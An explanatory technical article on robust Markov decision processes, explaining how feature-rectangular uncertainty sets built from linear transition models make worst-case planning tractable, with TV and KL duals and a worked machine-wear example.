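# Feature-rectangular uncertainty sets for robust Markov decision processes with linear models

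## What is a robust Markov decision process, and why does the shape of its uncertainty set matter?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers have used MDPs since the 1950s, at first for problems such as managing inventories, and most of reinforcement learning is built on them. The basic theory assumes that the probabilities of the outcomes are known. In practice people estimate them from a limited record of past transitions, and a plan that is best under the estimate can do badly under a slightly different model. A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with a set of plausible ones, called the uncertainty set, and the goal is to find the plan with the best worst-case result over that set. The idea goes back to Satia and Lave in 1973, and the field has been active since the mid-2000s.

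The shape of the uncertainty set, meaning which transition probabilities may vary together and which vary separately, largely determines whether computing the worst case is feasible and how pessimistic that worst case is. Feature-rectangular sets use a linear structure in the transition model to compromise between keeping the worst case computable and keeping it from being too pessimistic.

### Values, and safety as a value

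A finite-horizon MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a number of steps H, a reward r_h(s,a) for taking action a in state s at step h, and a transition model P, which gives a probability distribution P_h(·|s,a) over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. A policy π assigns a probability to each action at each step and in each state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action.

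The value V_h^π(s) is the expected sum of rewards from step h to the end, for a process that is in state s at step h and follows π. The Q-function Q_h^π(s,a) is the same expectation when the first action is a and π takes over afterwards. Bellman's recursion computes both, working backwards from the end. Set V_{H+1}(s) to whatever reward the final state pays, and then for h = H, H−1, …, 1 compute

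Q_h^π(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P_h(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}^π(s')

V_h^π(s) = Σ_a π_h(a|s) Q_h^π(s,a).

We can find the best policy, rather than evaluate a given one, by replacing the average in the second line with the largest Q_h(s,a) over all actions. This works because the choice of action in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another, so the best actions chosen separately in each state still form a policy.

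The probability of staying safe is a value of this kind. We merge all failures into one fail state and make it absorbing, so that every action there leads back to it. We set every reward along the way to zero and give a final reward of 1 in every state except fail. A run then receives 1 if it avoids failure for all H steps and 0 otherwise, so its expected total reward, V_1^π(s), is the safety probability from s. If the fail state were not absorbing, a process that failed at step 3 and later recovered would still receive 1. For example, a machine that avoids failure with probability 0.9 at each step has a safety probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 over three steps.

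Now let the transition model be any member of an uncertainty set U. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst member, and robust planning looks for the policy with the highest robust value:

max_π min_{P ∈ U} V_1^{π,P}(s).

The policy is fixed first, and the minimum is then taken over the models in U to find the worst one for that policy. For this reason, the literature often describes the problem as a game against an adversary who controls the transition probabilities. If the true model lies in U, the policy's true value is at least its robust value, so under the safety encoding the robust value is a lower bound on the true probability of staying safe.

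### Two ways to draw a ball

Most uncertainty sets consist of balls, each containing all distributions within some radius ρ of a nominal distribution, usually one estimated from data. The two most common distances are total variation and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability mass that must move to turn one distribution into another, or ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|. With only two outcomes, it is the change in the probability of either. If the nominal distribution is 0.9 safe and 0.1 failed, the TV ball of radius 0.05 contains every distribution with a safe probability between 0.85 and 0.95. If the worst case occurs at each of the three steps above, the probability of staying safe throughout is 0.85³, or about 0.614, compared with 0.729 under the nominal distribution.

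The KL divergence of q from the nominal p, also called relative entropy, is Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)). It measures changes by ratio, so doubling a small probability increases the divergence more than adding the same mass to a large one. If the nominal probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the distribution with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15 has a KL divergence of about 0.0122 (with natural logarithms). The KL ball of that radius has the same worst case as the TV ball of radius 0.05, but on the favourable side it lets the first probability rise only to about 0.943, compared with 0.95 for the TV ball.

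The two balls allow different failure probabilities when failure is rare. With a nominal failure probability of 1%, the same TV ball allows failure to rise to 6%, while the same KL ball allows only about 2.9%. With a nominal failure probability of zero, the TV ball still allows 5%, but the KL ball allows no failure at any radius, because the divergence becomes infinite as soon as q gives weight to an outcome that p excludes. Someone who estimates the nominal model from data with no failures and then draws KL balls around it will get a worst-case safety probability of 1, however large the balls are.

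### Why independence permits recursion

The simplest way to assemble balls into a set is to give every state-action pair its own. In a per-pair set, which papers call (s,a)-rectangular, the next-state distribution of each pair may be any member of its own set U_h(s,a), whatever the others do. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, credit this construction to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, both in 2005, who showed that a robust form of Bellman's recursion solves it:

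V_h(s) = max_a { r_h(s,a) + min_{q ∈ U_h(s,a)} Σ_{s'} q(s') V_{h+1}(s') }.

The recursion is correct for two reasons. First, probabilities are non-negative, so lowering a value at step h+1 can never raise the value at step h. This means the worst case can use the lowest possible value at every later state. Second, the pairs vary independently, so the worst distributions found separately for each pair together form a model that belongs to the set. A single model therefore attains the minima at all states.

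In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) makes the same point using a symmetry. Once the policy is fixed, finding the worst model is itself an MDP. It has the same states, its "actions" in state s are the admissible transition probabilities out of s, and its reward is the original reward with the sign reversed. Ordinary MDPs are easy because a policy can choose its action in each state independently, and the adversary's problem is just as easy when the adversary has the same freedom.

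That freedom need only hold between states. In an s-rectangular set, the transition probabilities of all actions in a state vary jointly, independently of other states. Goyal and Grand-Clement trace the idea to Epstein and Schneider in 2003 and, for a full treatment, to Wiesemann and colleagues in 2013. Such a set can be less pessimistic because it can exclude combinations that a per-pair set must admit, but the best policy may have to randomise, whereas a deterministic policy is always good enough for per-pair sets. For example, if one action in a state is safe with probability p and the other with probability 1−p, where p may be anything from 0 to 1, a policy that always takes the same action has a worst case of 0. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives ½ whatever p is. The per-pair version of this set would let both actions fail at once, so even the coin would have a worst case of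 0.

The recursion above requires independence across time steps as well as across states. It picks a new worst distribution at every step, so it minimises over models that may change from one step to the next. If the real system has one unchanging transition model, this set of models is larger than necessary, and the resulting value may be too low, though it is still a lower bound.

Memory can also help when the model never changes. In an example from Grand-Clément, a start state has two actions, one leading to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and the process then returns to the start. The uncertainty set contains only two models, which differ in which action leads to the reward. The best policy without memory picks an action at random, with equal probability, every time. A policy with memory does this only once, then uses the outcome to choose the correct action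 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 (each step's reward counts for nine-tenths of the one before), the worst-case return is about 2.37 without memory and 4.29 with it. This advantage disappears if the set also contains all mixtures of the two models, because in the equal mixture both actions have the same chance of leading to the reward, so past outcomes don't help the policy choose. More generally, Grand-Clément proves that if an s-rectangular set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and compact, some policy without memory is optimal. TV and KL balls are convex, so sets that give each state-action pair its own ball meet the condition.

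### What happens without independence

Suppose a process passes through two states, surviving the first with probability 0.9 + e and the second with probability 0.9 − e, where e is unknown but lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Because both states share the same e, a lower survival probability in one means a higher one in the other. The worst-case probability of surviving both is 0.81 − 0.05² = 0.8075. A backward recursion that takes the worst value in each state separately uses 0.85 both times and gives 0.7225, which no model in the uncertainty set produces.

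Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) note in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that, in general, value iteration (repeated application of the robust recursion) on a set without rectangular structure solves the problem for the set's s-rectangular hull, the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. The resulting value is a valid but conservative bound, and the resulting policy guards against models outside the original set.

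There is almost certainly no fast algorithm that handles the coupling exactly. Wiesemann and colleagues showed that deciding whether the worst-case value of a fixed policy passes a given threshold is strongly NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a general polyhedron. The problem is therefore at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method, even when all the numbers in it are small.

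Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues, shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with the classic hard problem of deciding whether a directed graph with n vertices has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a tour along the edges that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. Each vertex becomes a state with a single action, so there is only one policy. The uncertainty set contains every transition matrix that allows moves only along edges and whose rows and columns each sum to one. The process earns a reward of 1 whenever it is at the start vertex, so the worst model is the one that keeps it away from the start for as long as possible.

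The condition on the columns forces the process to divide its time evenly among the states it keeps visiting, so the expected time to return is at most n steps. With discount factor γ, the return is then at least 1/(1 − γ^n), with equality only if the process always comes back after exactly n steps. Some matrix in the set achieves this if and only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, so a fast method for computing the worst case would also quickly determine whether such a cycle exists. Only the column condition ties the rows together. Without it, each row can be chosen independently, and the recursion solves the problem easily.

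By contrast, Li and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm, again from Wiesemann and colleagues, for s-rectangular sets described by linear and convex quadratic constraints. Grand-Clément shows that, for a compact convex set, the robust recursion gives the right answer for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the set is s-rectangular. This result includes rewards that depend on the next state. Without such rewards, other shapes can also work, including the feature-rectangular set.

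Other shapes are appealing because rectangular sets discard information about how the states are related. Li and colleagues point out that, for large samples, the smallest confidence regions around a maximum-likelihood estimate of the transition model are ellipsoids that couple the states. Goyal and Grand-Clement object that in many applications the transition probabilities of different states depend on a few common factors, whereas a rectangular set lets the errors in different states vary independently.

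### Transition models that mix a few factors

A linear MDP builds the common factors into the transition model. In the form that robust planning uses, there are d factor distributions μ_1, …, μ_d over next states, which are unknown, and a feature map φ(s,a) = (φ_1(s,a), …, φ_d(s,a)), which is known. Each next-state distribution is a mixture:

P(s'|s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) μ_i(s'), with φ_i(s,a) ≥ 0 and Σ_i φ_i(s,a) = 1.

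The factors may differ at each step h, but the subscript is omitted here. The formula can be read as two draws, first a factor i with probability φ_i(s,a) and then a next state from μ_i. For example, a robot's floor may be dry or icy, and a step keeps the robot upright with probability 0.99 on dry floor and 0.8 on ice. A move with a 70% chance of landing on dry floor then keeps it upright with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.933. Data from any move that may land on ice gives information about every other such move. The fail state fits this form if it has its own feature, with weight one at fail and zero everywhere else, and that feature's factor distribution puts all its mass on fail.

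Goyal and Grand-Clement, who call this a factor matrix model, observe that every finite MDP has this form if d equals the number of state-action pairs, because each pair can have its own factor with a weight of one. The assumption is a meaningful restriction only when d is much smaller.

The usual definition of a linear MDP in reinforcement learning is weaker. Both P(s'|s,a) and the reward must be linear in some feature vector, but the features may be negative and the μ_i need not be probability distributions, as long as together they give valid probabilities for the true model. That is enough when there is only one model. Robust planning varies the factors, and valid probabilities at the centre of the uncertainty set do not guarantee valid probabilities elsewhere in it.

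In an example with two outcomes, safe and failed, the factors are μ_1 = (0.9, 0.1) and μ_2 = (0.5, 0.5), and a state-action pair has weights 1.2 and −0.2. The mixture is (0.98, 0.02), a valid distribution. Shifting μ_1 to (0.95, 0.05), a TV distance of only 0.05, changes the mixture to (1.04, −0.04), which is not a distribution because it has a negative entry.

If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the mixture is a probability distribution whichever distributions the factors are. This condition is also necessary if the factors can be any distributions. If a weight is negative and its factor puts all its probability on one state while the other factors put theirs on another, the first state gets a negative probability. If the weights do not sum to one, the mixed probabilities do not either.

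## How is a feature-rectangular set built from a linear model?

A feature-rectangular set keeps the weights of a linear model fixed and lets each factor distribution move within its own ball. Let μ⁰_i be the nominal value of factor i at a given step, and let B_i be the ball of radius ρ around it, measured in TV or KL divergence. At that step, the set contains every transition model of the form

P(s'|s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) μ_i(s'), with μ_i ∈ B_i for i = 1, …, d.

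Each of the H steps has its own balls. Choosing one member from each ball gives a model in the set, and no choice restricts another, whether at the same step or a different one.

The factors therefore vary independently, but the next-state distributions of two state-action pairs still change together if both pairs put weight on the same factor.

### A machine that wears out

A machine can be good (g), worn (w) or failed (f). While it works, the operator runs each shift slow or fast, and servicing after the shift can make a worn machine good again. Factor 1, (0.9, 0.1, 0), gives the probabilities that the machine is good, worn and failed after a light shift, and factor 2, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), gives them after a heavy shift. The features are the probabilities of a light and a heavy shift, which depend on the machine's state and the speed. For example, if the operator runs a good machine fast, light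 and heavy shifts are equally likely, so the next-state distribution is 0.5 × (0.9, 0.1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) = (0.55, 0.35, 0.1).

The table lists all the nominal distributions and one other model from the TV set of radius 0.05. In that model, factor 1 keeps its nominal value and factor 2 becomes (0.15, 0.6, 0.25), which moves 0.05 of its mass from good to failed.

| State and action | Weights on factors 1 and 2 | Nominal (g, w, f) | Perturbed (g, w, f) |
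|---|---|---|---|
| g, slow | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) |
| g, fast | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.55, 0.35, 0.1) | (0.525, 0.35, 0.125) |
| w, slow | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.62, 0.3, 0.08) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| w, fast | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.34, 0.5, 0.16) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) |
| f, either | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Each failure probability rises by 0.05 times the pair's weight on factor 2. The increase is 0.04 for a worn machine running fast and zero for a good machine running slowly, because it never has a heavy shift.

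The failed state has its own factor, so strictly speaking d is 3. The example keeps this factor fixed, but giving it a ball would not change the worst case. A KL ball would add no distributions, and a TV ball would add only distributions that let a failed machine recover, which can only raise the safety probability.

The set leaves out many models that a per-pair set would include. The row for g-slow is factor 1 itself, and factor 2 equals twice the row for g-fast minus the row for g-slow. The two rows for a good machine therefore determine the two rows for a worn one. In every model in the set,

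(row for w-slow) = 0.2 × (row for g-slow) + 0.8 × (row for g-fast).

No model in the set makes slow running riskier for a worn machine while leaving both rows for a good machine unchanged. Specifying a model in this set takes four numbers, two for each factor that can vary, compared with eight for a model in a per-pair set on the same machine.

### From cancer screening to reinforcement learning

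The construction comes from health economics. In *Data Uncertainty in Markov Chains*, Goh, Bayati and colleagues (2018) studied whether a new stool test for colorectal cancer was worth its cost compared with colonoscopy. Analysts usually model such questions with a Markov chain, in which patients move between health states with fixed probabilities and nobody makes decisions. There was little evidence on how well the new test worked, so many of the probabilities were uncertain.

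The usual approach was to vary one or two probabilities at a time, or to draw all of them at random as if they were independent. Goh and colleagues objected that both methods understate the uncertainty because neither covers the whole range of possible models. They instead computed the lowest and highest values of the chain over an entire uncertainty set, and concluded that the test was highly cost-effective relative to colonoscopy even though its performance was very uncertain.

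To make this computation feasible, they required every row of the transition matrix to be a fixed-weight mixture of K uncertain vectors, each varying within its own convex set. This is the definition above, applied to a chain without actions. Their sets need not be balls. One of their examples contains every distribution whose entries each lie within a given confidence interval.

Goyal and Grand-Clement extended the model to include actions, so the weights depend on both the state and the action, and the task is to find the best policy as well as the worst case of a given one. They also showed that the mixture form alone does not make the problem tractable, because if the factors may vary jointly in any convex set, the form covers every convex uncertainty set, including those for which the worst case is NP-hard to compute. They therefore assumed that the factors vary independently, which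 they called r-rectangularity, where r is the number of factors. As far as they knew, theirs was the first set that links the transition probabilities of different states and still lets one compute an optimal robust policy.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, brought the set into reinforcement learning under the name d-rectangular and noted that it is the same as the r-rectangular set. In their setting, the factors have to be estimated from a dataset. They also assume that the reward is linear in the features, which makes the robust Q-function linear in them too.

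Ma and colleagues put the balls around the factors so that worst-case values stay linear in the features. Earlier methods for large problems computed a worst-case value for each state-action pair from a per-pair set, then fitted a linear function of the features to these values. Ma and colleagues give an example with one state, one step and an action a between 0 and 1. The reward for action 0 comes from one normal distribution and the reward for action 1 from another. For an action in between, the reward comes from the first with probability 1 − a and from the second with probability a. The per-pair worst-case values are not linear in a, and the fitted line puts actions 0 and 1 in the wrong order. If the balls surround the two normal distributions instead, and their worst-case means are v_0 and v_1, the worst-case value of action a is (1 − a)v_0 + a v_1, which is exactly linear in a, so there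 is no fitting error.

### One set of factors, or a copy for every pair

Papers that use the name "feature-rectangular" don't all define the set the same way. Goyal and Grand-Clement use one matrix of factors for the whole model, and Ma and colleagues use one at each step, so a change to a factor affects every state-action pair that uses it. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, say they adopt the same notion, but they write the set as a product over state-action pairs. Each pair can take any mixture Σ_i φ_i(s,a) μ_i with every μ_i in its ball, regardless of the choices at other pairs. Read literally, this lets the same factor differ from one pair to another.

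In the machine example, suppose factor 2 takes its perturbed value for w-fast and its nominal value everywhere else. The row for w-fast is then (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and all the other rows are nominal. Liu and Xu's definition includes this model, but the shared definition excludes it because nominal rows for g-slow and g-fast force the row for w-fast to be nominal too.

The product version is the smallest per-pair set that contains the shared version. It is generally smaller than the per-pair set that puts a ball of the same radius around each row. For example, a TV ball of radius 0.05 around the nominal row for g-fast lets the failure probability fall from 0.1 to 0.05. In the product version it can fall only to 0.075, because half the weight is on factor 1, whose failure probability is already zero.

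Grand-Clément proves that if the rewards do not depend on the next state, the two versions give every policy the same robust value, because the worst member of a ball is then the same for every pair. The choice of version therefore does not affect the algorithm, but it does affect what the robust value means. For example, if heavy shifts are slightly harder on worn machines than on good ones, the true model may lie outside the shared set but inside the product set. In that case the robust value is still a lower bound on performance, because it is the same for both sets. However, only the shared version links states, since the product version lets each row vary independently.

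### One factor, and one factor per pair

The number of factors determines how strongly the rows depend on one another. At one extreme, each state-action pair has its own factor, so the ball around each factor is a ball around that pair's row, and the shared and product versions coincide. Goyal and Grand-Clement use this construction to show that every per-pair set is feature-rectangular. Any result about feature-rectangular sets therefore also covers per-pair sets, although a bound that grows with d will be large for them.

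At the other extreme, d = 1 and all rows are equal. In an example from Goyal and Grand-Clement, two states have one action each and share a single factor. If the nominal factor gives a 0.9 chance of moving to the first state and the TV radius is 0.05, this chance can be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, but it must be the same from both states. The set is not s-rectangular, because an s-rectangular set that contained all these models would also contain a model with 0.85 from one state and 0.95 from the other.

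There are also s-rectangular sets that are not feature-rectangular. In the earlier example of two actions with safety probabilities p and 1 − p, the best policy tosses a coin. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that a feature-rectangular set always has a best policy that is deterministic, so no choice of factors and weights can reproduce this set. As Grand-Clément points out, the definition requires only that some factors and weights exist, so the easiest way to show that a set is not feature-rectangular is to find a property that all feature-rectangular sets have and this one lacks.

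### What a factor stands for, and where the weights come from

The most common interpretation of the factors in reinforcement learning is soft state aggregation. Ordinary aggregation sorts state-action pairs into d groups and assumes that all pairs in a group have the same next-state distribution. Soft aggregation gives each pair a probability of belonging to each group, and these probabilities are the pair's features. Each factor is the next-state distribution of one group. In the machine example, the groups are light and heavy shifts.

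This is a strong assumption, because a group's next-state distribution has to be the same for all its members. A heavy shift must lead to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) whether the machine was good or worn, so the current state can influence the next one only through the weights. Goyal and Grand-Clement express this as a limit on rank, with the transition matrix between states having rank at most d under any policy. Systems whose next state depends closely on the current one quickly break this limit. For example, if some action leaves each of n states unchanged, its transition matrix is the identity, which has rank n, so the model needs at least n factors.

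In the medical setting, a factor can instead represent a data source. Goh and colleagues describe a case in which m sources each estimate the same row. Each source contributes its own uncertain vector, and the row is the average of these vectors, with a weight of 1/m on each. Goh and colleagues also use shared factors to express correlation between rows. Two rows that put all their weight on the same vector are perfectly correlated, and partial weights give weaker correlation.

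The learning papers give no method for obtaining the weights. Ma and colleagues assume that the feature map is known in advance, as do Liu and Xu. Liu and Xu add that normalisation can make the features non-negative with a sum of one. This is true if the original features and factors are already non-negative. One can then multiply each feature by the total mass of its factor and divide the factor by the same number. The new weights sum to one because the probabilities do. Normalisation does not help with negative features. The weights 1.2 and −0.2 in the earlier example already sum to one, and the only remedy there is to choose different factors.

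In their experiments, Goyal and Grand-Clément instead start from an estimated transition model and compute the factor matrix from it. Grand-Clément relates this construction to non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes a non-negative matrix as a product of two smaller non-negative ones. With this approach, the weights come from the same data as the factors and contain the same kind of error, but the uncertainty set allows for error only in the factors.

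The choice of weights can change the set completely even when the nominal model stays the same. Suppose we replace the light- and heavy-shift factors with three factors that put all their mass on g, w and f respectively. The weights of each pair are then its nominal next-state probabilities, for example (0.55, 0.35, 0.1) for g-fast, and the nominal model is still the one in the table. But a KL ball around a point mass contains only that point mass, so the KL set now contains only the nominal model, whatever the radius. This is because all the uncertain probabilities are now in the weights, which are assumed exact.

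One way to relax this is to let the weights vary too. Grand-Clément describes a larger set in which each pair's weights can take any value in their own set, independently of the factors and of the other pairs. If all the sets involved are compact and the rewards do not depend on the next state, the worst case is still as easy to handle as for a per-pair set. With this larger set, a modeller who is unsure how often fast running leads to a heavy shift could give that probability a range.

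## Why can the worst case be computed one feature at a time, and when does that fail?

For every state-action pair, the robust recursion uses the lowest expected next value over the allowed next-state distributions. A feature-rectangular set reduces this to d minimisations per step, one for each factor distribution, regardless of the number of states and actions. The reduction relies on the weights being non-negative and the reward not depending on the next state.

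### One minimum per factor

Suppose we already have the robust value function V_{h+1} for the next step. The worst expected next value of the pair (s,a) is

min over μ_1 ∈ B_1, …, μ_d ∈ B_d of Σ_i φ_i(s,a) Σ_{s'} μ_i(s') V_{h+1}(s').

Each term of the outer sum contains only one factor, and the factors vary independently, so we can minimise each term on its own. Multiplying a term by a non-negative weight does not change which member of B_i makes it smallest. Write z_{h,i} for the result of the i-th minimisation:

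z_{h,i} = min_{μ ∈ B_i} Σ_{s'} μ(s') V_{h+1}(s').

The robust Bellman equation is then

Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_i φ_i(s,a) z_{h,i}

V_h(s) = max_a Q_h(s,a).

The numbers z_{h,1}, …, z_{h,d} depend on V_{h+1} but not on s or a, so the robust Q-function is the reward plus a linear function of the features. If the reward is also linear, with r_h(s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) θ_{h,i}, then Q_h is linear in the features with coefficients θ_{h,i} + z_{h,i}. These Hd coefficients over all H steps are enough to recover the robust policy, because the best action in any state is the one with the largest Q_h.

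The argument fails when a weight is negative. Suppose one pair has weight 0.5 on a factor and another has weight −0.2 on it. The worst case for the first pair uses the member of the ball with the lowest expected next value, but the worst case for the second uses the member with the highest, so no single choice of the factor gives both.

### A single model attains every minimum

The recursion gives the worst case over the set, not a lower value. Fix a policy, and replace the maximum over actions with the policy's average. At step h, let μ*_i be a member of B_i that attains z_{h,i}. The worst case for every state-action pair minimizes the same expectation, so μ*_i is the worst choice of factor i for all pairs at once. The model built from μ*_1, …, μ*_d at every step belongs to the set, and the recursion computes its value. As with per-pair sets, no other model in the set has a lower value.

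This is also why the shared and product versions of the set give every policy the same robust value. Letting a factor differ between state-action pairs doesn't help the adversary, because it chooses every copy of factor i to minimise the same expectation.

The best policy can be deterministic for a related reason. The value of randomising in state s is an average of Q_h(s,a) over the actions, which cannot exceed the largest Q_h(s,a). This argument works only if the worst factors do not depend on how the policy randomises. It fails in the earlier example of two actions with safety probabilities p and 1 − p, where the worst p is 0 for one action and 1 for the other.

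Goyal and Grand-Clement prove the stronger result that the best robust policy is also an ordinary optimal policy for its own worst-case model. A planner who learned the adversary's model before choosing a policy would therefore do no better than one who had to choose first. Remembering past states and actions does not help either.

Goyal and Grand-Clement derive the numbers z_{h,i} from the adversary's problem against a fixed policy π. This problem is itself an MDP, and on a feature-rectangular set it needs only d states, one for each factor. In factor i, the adversary chooses a distribution μ_i from B_i, and the next state s' is drawn from it. The policy then acts in s', and the next factor is j with probability Σ_a π(a|s') φ_j(s',a). The adversary's value in factor i is the expected next value under μ_i, and z_{h,i} is the lowest value the adversary can achieve there. Goh and colleagues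 already had an algorithm for evaluating a fixed policy, but according to Goyal and Grand-Clement it does not lead directly to the best policy.

Grand-Clément describes another route, which he credits to a 2019 suggestion from Erick Delage. It adds d new states to the original MDP, one for each factor. Taking action a in state s leads to factor state i with probability φ_i(s,a), which is fixed and known. Each factor state has only one action and no reward, and from factor state i the process moves to an ordinary state according to μ_i. Each original step becomes two, so a discounted problem uses the square root of the original discount factor. Only the transition rows of the factor states are uncertain, and they vary independently, so the enlarged problem has a per-pair uncertainty set and all the standard results for such sets apply.

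### From a ball to one number

Each z_{h,i} is the lowest expectation of V_{h+1} over a ball around the nominal factor μ⁰_i. For a TV ball, the worst distribution takes probability ρ away from the states with the highest values, starting at the top, and puts it on the state with the lowest value. Write E_i for the expectation under μ⁰_i and V_min for the lowest value of V_{h+1} over all states. The result is

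z_{h,i} = max_α { E_i[min(V_{h+1}, α)] − ρ(α − V_min) },

where α ranges from V_min to the highest value. This is called the dual of the original problem, and it replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number. The best α is the level at which the removal of probability stops. Everything above α goes, along with enough of the mass at α to make up ρ. Capping the values at α and then subtracting ρα removes exactly this contribution, and adding ρV_min accounts for the new position of the mass.

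V_min is awkward in a large problem because it is a minimum over all states, including those that never appear in the data. A fail state makes it unnecessary to search for this minimum. If rewards are non-negative and the fail state is absorbing with zero reward, its value is zero and no other state has a lower one. The dual becomes

z_{h,i} = max_{α ≥ 0} { E_i[min(V_{h+1}, α)] − ρα },

which involves only the states that the nominal factor can reach.

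The fail state also makes the set more pessimistic, because every TV ball now contains the distribution (1 − ρ)μ⁰_i plus mass ρ on the fail state. This means z_{h,i} is at most (1 − ρ)E_i[V_{h+1}]. Over H steps, a policy's robust safety probability is therefore at most (1 − ρ)^H times its nominal one, a factor of about 0.006 for ρ = 0.05 and H = 100.

The dual for a KL ball is

z_{h,i} = max_{β > 0} { −β log E_i[exp(−V_{h+1}/β)] − βρ }.

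Here β penalizes the adversary for each unit of divergence. For a given β, the adversary's best response multiplies the nominal probability of each state s' by a number proportional to exp(−V_{h+1}(s')/β), which shifts probability toward states with low values. A state with nominal probability zero stays at zero, so the formula needs no minimum over all states.

Grand-Clément points out that the KL minimum is a known measure of financial risk, the entropic value at risk at level e^{−ρ}. The recursion applies this measure at every step. Applying it once, to the total reward of the episode, would instead give the adversary a single KL budget for the whole trajectory, which it could distribute unevenly and in response to past states. The resulting constraints link different states and steps, so the recursion no longer works.

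### Why TV is easier to estimate than KL or chi-square

The nominal factors are usually unknown, and the duals differ in how easily data can replace them. In the TV dual, the only unknown quantity for a given α is E_i[min(V_{h+1}, α)], which is linear in μ⁰_i. Mixing these expectations with the weights of a pair (s,a) gives the expected capped value after that pair,

Σ_i φ_i(s,a) E_i[min(V_{h+1}, α)] = E[min(V_{h+1}(s'), α) | s, a],

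so an ordinary linear regression of capped next values on the features estimates all d expectations together. (How accurate such regressions are is the subject of a later section.) The term ρα needs no data.

Regression can also estimate the expectation in the KL dual, E_i[exp(−V_{h+1}/β)], but the dual then takes its logarithm. An error of ε in the expectation changes the result by roughly βε divided by the expectation. When β is small, the expectation can be close to zero, which makes this change much larger. Noise can even make the estimate negative, and then the logarithm is undefined.

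The chi-square divergence of q from p is Σ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x), another common way to define the balls. Its dual subtracts a multiple of a standard deviation:

z_{h,i} = max_α { E_i[min(V_{h+1}, α)] − √(ρ Var_i[min(V_{h+1}, α)]) }.

Estimating the variance requires a second regression, for the squared capped values, as well as the square of the first estimate. Taking the square root then magnifies errors when the variance is close to zero. In all three cases the robust Q-function is linear in the features, but for KL and chi-square each coefficient depends nonlinearly on the nominal factor.

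### The machine over two shifts

For the machine that wears out, take H = 2 and TV balls of radius 0.05. The final values are V_3 = (1, 1, 0) for good, worn and failed. The nominal survival probability is 1 under factor 1 (a light shift) and 0.8 under factor 2 (a heavy shift). The adversary can move 0.05 of the probability in each factor to failure, so z_{2,1} = 0.95 and z_{2,2} = 0.75. Averaging these values with the feature weights gives Q_2. For example, the value of running a worn machine slowly is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. Slow running is best in both working states, so V_2 = (0.95, 0.87, 0).

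At step 1, the highest next value is 0.95, in the good state. Both factors put at least 0.05 of their mass there, so the best α is 0.95:

z_{1,1} = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.87 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.8945

z_{1,2} = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.87 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.6645.

The table compares these numbers with the nominal ones, which come from the same calculation with ρ = 0.

| | Step 2, nominal | Step 2, robust | Step 1, nominal | Step 1, robust |
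|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 (light shift) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.992 | 0.8945 |
| Factor 2 (heavy shift) | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.752 | 0.6645 |
| g, slow | 1 | 0.95 | 0.992 | 0.8945 |
| g, fast | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.872 | 0.7795 |
| w, slow | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.896 | 0.8025 |
| w, fast | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.8 | 0.7105 |

A good machine survives both shifts with nominal probability 0.992 and robust probability 0.8945. For a worn machine, the probabilities are 0.896 and 0.8025. Running slowly is always best because it puts more weight on factor 1, which has the higher value at both steps.

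The worst factors at step 1 are (0.85, 0.1, 0.05) and (0.15, 0.6, 0.25). At step 2, the good and worn states have the same value, so the adversary can take the mass from either, and the step-1 factors are worst there too. A single model used at both steps therefore attains the robust value. Evaluating that model from the good state gives 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.87 = 0.8945, which matches the recursion. In general, V_{h+1} changes from step to step, and the worst factors may change with it.

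Suppose instead that the uncertainty sets are KL balls of radius 0.0122, which has the same worst case as the TV radius 0.05 when the nominal safety probability is 0.9. A light shift has no nominal chance of failure, so every distribution in its ball also gives failure probability zero, and z_{2,1} = 1. For a heavy shift, the dual is largest near β = 2.74, which gives z_{2,2} ≈ 0.735. The value of a worn machine at step 2 is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.735 = 0.894. At step 1, the adversary can only make wear more likely, raising its probability after a light shift from 0.1 to 0.15. The robust survival probability from the good state is about 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.894 = 0.984, much closer to the nominal 0.992 than the TV result is.

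In the example, a single KL budget of 0.0122 for the whole episode gives a lowest survival probability under slow running of about 0.975, compared with 0.984 when each step has its own ball of that radius. The adversary does better with the single budget because, to fail, the machine must first become worn, which is rare. Changing the transitions out of a state uses the budget only in proportion to how often the process visits that state, so a large change in the worn state uses little of it.

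### What a step costs

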